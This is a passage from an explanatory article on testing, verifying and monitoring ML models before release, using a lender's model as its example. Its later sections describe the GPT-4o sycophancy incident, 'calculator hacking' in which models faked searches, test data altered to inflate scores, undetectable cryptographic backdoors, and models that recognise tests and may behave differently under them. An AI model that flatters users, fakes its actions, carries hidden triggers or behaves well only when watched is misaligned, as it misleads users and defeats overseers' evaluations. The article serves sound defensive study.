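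For larger networks, the number of cases can grow exponentially. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes the exact calculation as #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems such as 3-SAT. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore approximate the preimage with the linear bounds that verifiers already use. Wherever a lower bound on *f* is at least 0.5, *f* must be at least 0.5 too, so those points form a shape inside the preimage. The program divides the region and repeats the calculation until the shapes cover a target share of the preimage. Upper bounds give a shape that contains the whole preimage.

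In tests on nine networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with a coverage target of 90%, PREMAP on average covered 90.8% of the preimage with 15 shapes in 10.8 seconds. An exact method needed 131 shapes and 6,363 seconds, or almost two hours. The 90.8% is an estimate from random points, but the property provably holds everywhere inside the shapes.

PREMAP takes longer on larger input regions. For a controller with 512 hidden units, it took about three minutes to cover 75% of the preimage. When the researchers tripled the range of one input, it took almost ten minutes and needed 677 shapes instead of 211.

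These percentages measure volume, and real applicants may be concentrated in a small part of a region. Suppose the lender uses PREMAP on its rule about approving high earners. It can take 300 random applicants who qualify under the rule and check a few inequalities to see whether each lies inside the proved shapes. If 297 do, the lender can say with 95% confidence that at most about 2.6% of such applicants fall outside. The rule provably holds for every applicant inside the shapes, apart from any rounding in the deployed model, and staff can review the rest.

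A looser version of this backward reasoning can flag doubtful predictions after release. In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) work back from a desired output to derive approximate conditions on the inputs. Across 29 models, violations of these conditions correlated with wrong predictions at 0.88. The conditions are therefore useful as a warning, but they can't prove that any single prediction is right or wrong.

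### An order of work and its costs

A proof applies to one set of weights, so retraining the model makes the proof obsolete. The lender should therefore look for weak slices and easy counterexamples first, make all the repairs it can in one round of retraining, and save the long verification runs for the model it intends to release.

| Step | Data and labels | Access to the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
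| 1. Search for weak slices | Existing labelled test data | Predictions | Seconds to minutes of computing |
| 2. Measure suspected slices again | Fresh labelled examples | Predictions | Labels |
| 3. Write properties and search for counterexamples | No labels | Predictions, or weights for a faster search | Experts' time |
| 4. Retrain, then repeat the first three steps | More training data and fresh test data | Weights | Data, labels and computing |
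| 5. Run a verifier on the final model | No labels | Weights | Seconds to hours per property |
| 6. Sample where proof fails | Realistic inputs, with labels if no program can judge the output | Predictions | About 300 trials without a failure for a 1% limit, or 3,000 for 0.1% |

Labels often take the longest to get. The lender may have to wait years to find out whether new borrowers repay. Several experts normally label each medical image, but Paleyes and colleagues report that this is rarely feasible for large datasets.

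If the lender buys its model from a supplier and receives only scores, it can measure slices and search for counterexamples itself. For a proof, it needs the weights or a verifier's results from the supplier. Verification may also require paid software. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN needed a licence for the Gurobi solver on some benchmarks, and two other tools needed MATLAB. Vibecheck needed no outside licence. Most tools ran on a cloud machine whose graphics processor had 24 gigabytes of memory, which is more than the lender's small network should require.

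The lender also has to verify the version it will release. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which slightly changes its answers. Tumlin and colleagues used NNV3 to test whether a digit classifier would keep its answers if rounding to eight bits changed the weights in one layer. NNV3 proved this for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method proved it for 13. If the lender already has the compressed model, verifying that model directly is simpler than allowing for every possible rounding.

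For a model too large to verify, NNV3 can give a statistical guarantee instead. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on three properties of a small object detector, and each took about two minutes. The method used 9,230 sampled inputs per property to estimate the range of possible outputs. It guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 99.9% of inputs from the same distribution produce outputs within that range. Up to one input in a thousand could still break the property, so this check belongs with the sampling in step 6.

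Before seeing the results, the lender should decide which properties must hold without exception and how large a gap in error rates it will accept. It shouldn't combine the results into one score, because a proof about income doesn't help the young self-employed people whom the model wrongly rejects. If retraining makes the model monotonic but leaves the slice's error rate at 24%, the lender could release the model for other applicants and have staff decide applications from this slice, about 3% of the total. Staff may also make mistakes, so the lender should measure their error rate on the same kind of applicant.

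### What release rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act is the most relevant law for a European version of this lender. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. According to the Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions that come with a high-risk system must state its accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe its performance for specific people or groups "when appropriate", so a confirmed weak slice is hard to leave out.

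The technical documentation must meet a similar requirement, without that qualification. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, it must include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" for whom the developer intends the system. Neither passage sets a maximum difference between groups or requires a mathematical proof. A developer could report accuracy separately by age and by employment type and still leave out the much higher error rate for young self-employed people.

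These duties don't apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses with a later deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* page gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the instructions in such cases. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028.

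In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices report performance for subgroups such as those based on sex, age and race. But checking demographic groups isn't enough. When a hospital's model missed collapsed lungs, the weak slice depended on whether the X-ray showed a chest drain.

Aviation has gone further with formal methods. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published a joint report, ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"). It examines how formal methods could supply evidence for approving machine-learning systems, and its example is a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part. The report is a research study, so it doesn't oblige manufacturers to prove anything.

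For example, Tumlin and colleagues report that NNV3 proved 10 of 62 properties for a Collins network of this kind, found counterexamples to 47 and left 5 undecided. Before judging the network unfit for use, engineers would have to compare the counterexamples with readings from real aircraft to find out which failures could happen in service.

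## Failures that escape both methods

Even if the lender repairs its weak slice and a verifier proves that a raise never lowers an applicant's score, the model can still fail after release. The slice report counts only the errors somebody chose to measure, on data that may not resemble later applicants. The proof covers only the stated condition. If an outside supplier trained the model, the supplier may also have hidden something in it.

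### A fault that nobody measured

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

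Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. The company discounted the testers' impressions and released the model. By Sunday, three days after the rollout began, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

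Slicing the A/B results would probably not have exposed the model's sycophancy. A search for weak slices needs a measure of failure, and if that measure is how often users dislike a reply, flattery counts as success. The users who most wanted flattery might have looked like the model's best slice. A verifier couldn't have caught it either, because nobody has an exact definition of sycophancy.

OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to add an optional trial phase for users. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. This last change is the most useful, because it can catch a fault that nobody has named yet. Tests for a known fault can also miss its opposite. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than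 its predecessor but slightly more likely to discourage or moralise.

### When use differs from the test

The lender's test data describe past applicants. If young self-employed people grow from 3% of applicants to 15%, the overall error rate will rise from 8% to about 10%, even though the model is no worse for any group. The lender can predict this rise from its slice results, but it can't predict the effect of a change in how often people with the same records repay. In a recession, for example, they may repay less often, and every error rate the lender measured would then be out of date. Paleyes and colleagues list this kind of change, called concept drift, among the problems of keeping a released model current.

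A proof about the weights still holds after both changes, but applicants may move outside the region it covers. If the lender proved its rule for incomes up to $500,000, inflation will slowly raise more applicants' incomes above that limit.

Small differences between the test system and the released one can matter more than changes in the inputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe such a case at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Some of its models used the web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search, a behaviour called "calculator hacking". The researchers had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and, before looking at the figures from real use, fixed a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The rate in real use was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast.

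To find the cause of the errors, the researchers repeated the exercise with conversations from GPT-5.4's own release, so that the users' messages came from the right period. Most of the largest errors remained. If the test system had matched the real one perfectly, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software that served real users. They have since fixed this.

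A developer can reduce the risk by testing the system it will deploy on recent inputs. Misbehaviour rates can also change after release, so the same measurements should continue. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's release than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of the variation.

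### Test data that flatters the model

Someone can also alter test data to make a bad model look good. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) took images that a model misclassified and changed them slightly to push the model towards the right answer. This reverses the usual search for counterexamples, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. They changed no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255, so a person would hardly notice.

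One network trained on randomly labeled photographs classified 9.8% of ordinary test photographs correctly, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes, but 100% of the altered ones. A simple, untrained network scored 8.6% on the ordinary photographs and 99.6% on the altered ones. The altered photographs still had correct labels, so checking the labels by hand would not have revealed the manipulation. Tao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plant such images on the internet, where developers collect test data, or alter a road sign on a route where regulators test self-driving cars.

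Verification offers a partial defence. If the original photograph was at most 8 steps from the altered one, a verifier checking local robustness at that size would cover it. A model that got the original wrong can't be certified as correct throughout that region, so the network's certified accuracy on the altered photographs could be no higher than 9.8%. But this check is useful only for models trained to be provably robust. Well-trained ordinary networks also had almost no resistance to changes of this size, so their certified accuracy would be close to zero too.

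An attacker can alter test data so that a model scores better than it should, but needs the model, or one like it, to work out the changes. Tao and colleagues tried several kinds of robust training, which made scores harder to inflate this way but didn't remove the risk. A simpler precaution is to collect test data independently and keep it away from anyone who could gain from a good result.

Test data can make a new model look better than it is, even if no one has tampered with the data. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. If a developer tests them only on prompts that the old model failed, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a version of this problem. Its fixed set of prompts for getting around safety training came from programs instructed to defeat earlier models,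 so OpenAI expected those models to do worse on it. The company wrote half the prompts in each test with an attacker that it had not used to train Astra. This helps show whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't remove Astra's advantage over the older models.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor and secretly sells applicants instructions for changing the last few digits of the loan amount so that the model always approves the loan.

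The first of the paper's two main results applies to every training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. The dishonest trainer adds a small program to the model. This program treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and if the signature is valid, it sets the model's output. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. An engineer who reads the model's weights might notice the added program but still couldn't trigger it.

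The second result hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It covers a simple kind of network that classifies an input *x* by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\!\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big).$$

The numbers in each *g* are random, and training sets only the weights *w*. A dishonest trainer follows the training method exactly but picks the *g*'s so that adding a secret key to *x* shifts each angle by very nearly half a turn. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and the decision flips. Without the key, telling these *g*'s apart from random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible even for quantum computers. A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies instead on the assumption that certain patterns hidden in random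 data are infeasible to find.

Tests of accuracy on held-out data don't detect these backdoors, and neither do statistical searches for odd patterns inside the network. A proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data doesn't rule them out unless it also covers the random numbers used in training. A few more rounds of training may not remove them either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that ordinary training no longer changes it.

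If a small change can trigger the backdoor, the property that no small change alters the decision is false, and a sound verifier won't prove it. But the verifier also can't efficiently prove the property for networks of the same kind without a backdoor. If it could, the lender could detect the backdoor by checking which networks it failed to certify, and the theorem rules that out. The verifier would probably time out in both cases.

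Later papers have found weaknesses in the 2022 results and extended them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that the backdoor in the cosine network gives its owner no real advantage, because anyone can efficiently find more effective misleading inputs without the key. The paper's own construction works for deep networks and does give the owner a large advantage. It makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could, for example, cause a false match in a face-search system. It requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between their inputs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the approach to already trained image classifiers.

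One response is to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To get *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, then the sum of the two results. At least one of the three steps goes wrong at most 45% of the time, so repeating them with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer is very reliable. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one pair of *x* and *y* gains nothing, because the program almost never receives that pair directly.

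The same paper applies this to learned models, but only where the true answers nearly follow certain simple kinds of rule, such as a linear formula. A lender whose data were that simple could probably train its own model. Randomized smoothing is less demanding but also less secure, because it samples inputs close to the applicant's, and a dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's answers for all of them. Similarly, rounding loan amounts to the nearest $100 would erase a trigger in the last two digits, but a supplier who expected the rounding could use a trigger that changes the amount by more.

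Attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data have much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that they can't hide a trigger rule this way. If the model can learn the rule from 500 labelled examples, a defender with as many can run the same training and recover it. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In tests on four language models, the attack and the defence either improved together or both stayed at chance. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, and these may not exist until after an attack. The result also doesn't apply to a supplier who sets the weights or the random numbers directly.

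The lender's best protection is therefore to train the model itself, or at least supply the random numbers and require proof that the supplier used them. That works if the supplier only provides computing power, but is much harder if the lender also depends on the supplier to design the training.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

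Some models also mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite 2025 findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how one outside evaluator declined that year to give a verdict on a leading model because the model too often mentioned being tested. The newsletter Transformer reports that another evaluator, Apollo Research, tested GPT-6 Astra but concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

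Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as when they didn't say so. But OpenAI says awareness of testing has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. The evidence that models can recognise tests is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much this changes their behaviour, and the effect probably differs between models and tasks.

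Even an uncertain effect is a problem for slicing. Let *q* be the share of prompts in a slice that the model takes for a test, *e*<sub>T</sub> its failure rate on those prompts and *e*<sub>R</sub> its failure rate on the rest. The slice's overall failure rate is

$$q\,e_T + (1-q)\,e_R .$$

Suppose the model fails on 1% of the prompts it classifies as tests and 20% of the others. If it classifies 99% of the test prompts as tests, the measured failure rate is about 1.2%. If it classifies only 5% of real prompts as tests, the failure rate in use is about 19%. Adding test prompts would only make the developer more confident in the 1.2% figure. Slicing the results by the model's classification would hardly help, because a test with 1,000 prompts would contain only about ten that the model classified as real.

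A proof about the model's weights would cover every prompt in a region, whether it looked like a test or like real use, so the model couldn't pass by behaving well only on prompts that looked like tests. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable for a model that can recognise a test. The most advanced result for a whole language model concerns tiny shifts in the inputs of GPT-2 small, and most harmful behaviour lacks the exact definition that a proof would need.

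*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment on a model trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. Researchers adjusted the model's internal activations during a test, which made it behave as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers knew what behaviour to expect because they had trained it in.

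### Testing on past conversations

OpenAI developed its method of replaying past conversations, which produced the calculator-hacking forecast, partly to solve this problem. The developer cuts off a real conversation after a user message, has the new model write the next reply, and uses another model to grade it. Williams and colleagues applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

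When asked, GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It often recognised the conventional tests from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. But GPT-5.2 had also produced the original conversations used for the replays. A new model would normally see earlier replies by an older model, and Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a conversation affects how real it seems, even after as many as nine of the last messages are regenerated. Replays may therefore be easier to recognise when the old and new models differ.

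Replaying also gave better forecasts than OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts. Where both methods applied and the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, replaying predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, though, replaying was no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. It beat that assumption mainly where the rates had changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

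Replaying is harder when a model works as an agent, because its actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the result of each action. A third model, given a real run and a simulated one, at first mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected by chance, after the simulating model got access to the original code and records of earlier actions.

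In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Graders often rely on that reasoning to detect deception, so some of the drop in flags may be due to misbehaviour they missed.

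Outside researchers can replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts for OpenAI's models based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Neither source is likely to reveal very rare failures. Old conversations also contain few requests that only a more capable model could carry out, so replaying them can miss failures that come with new abilities.
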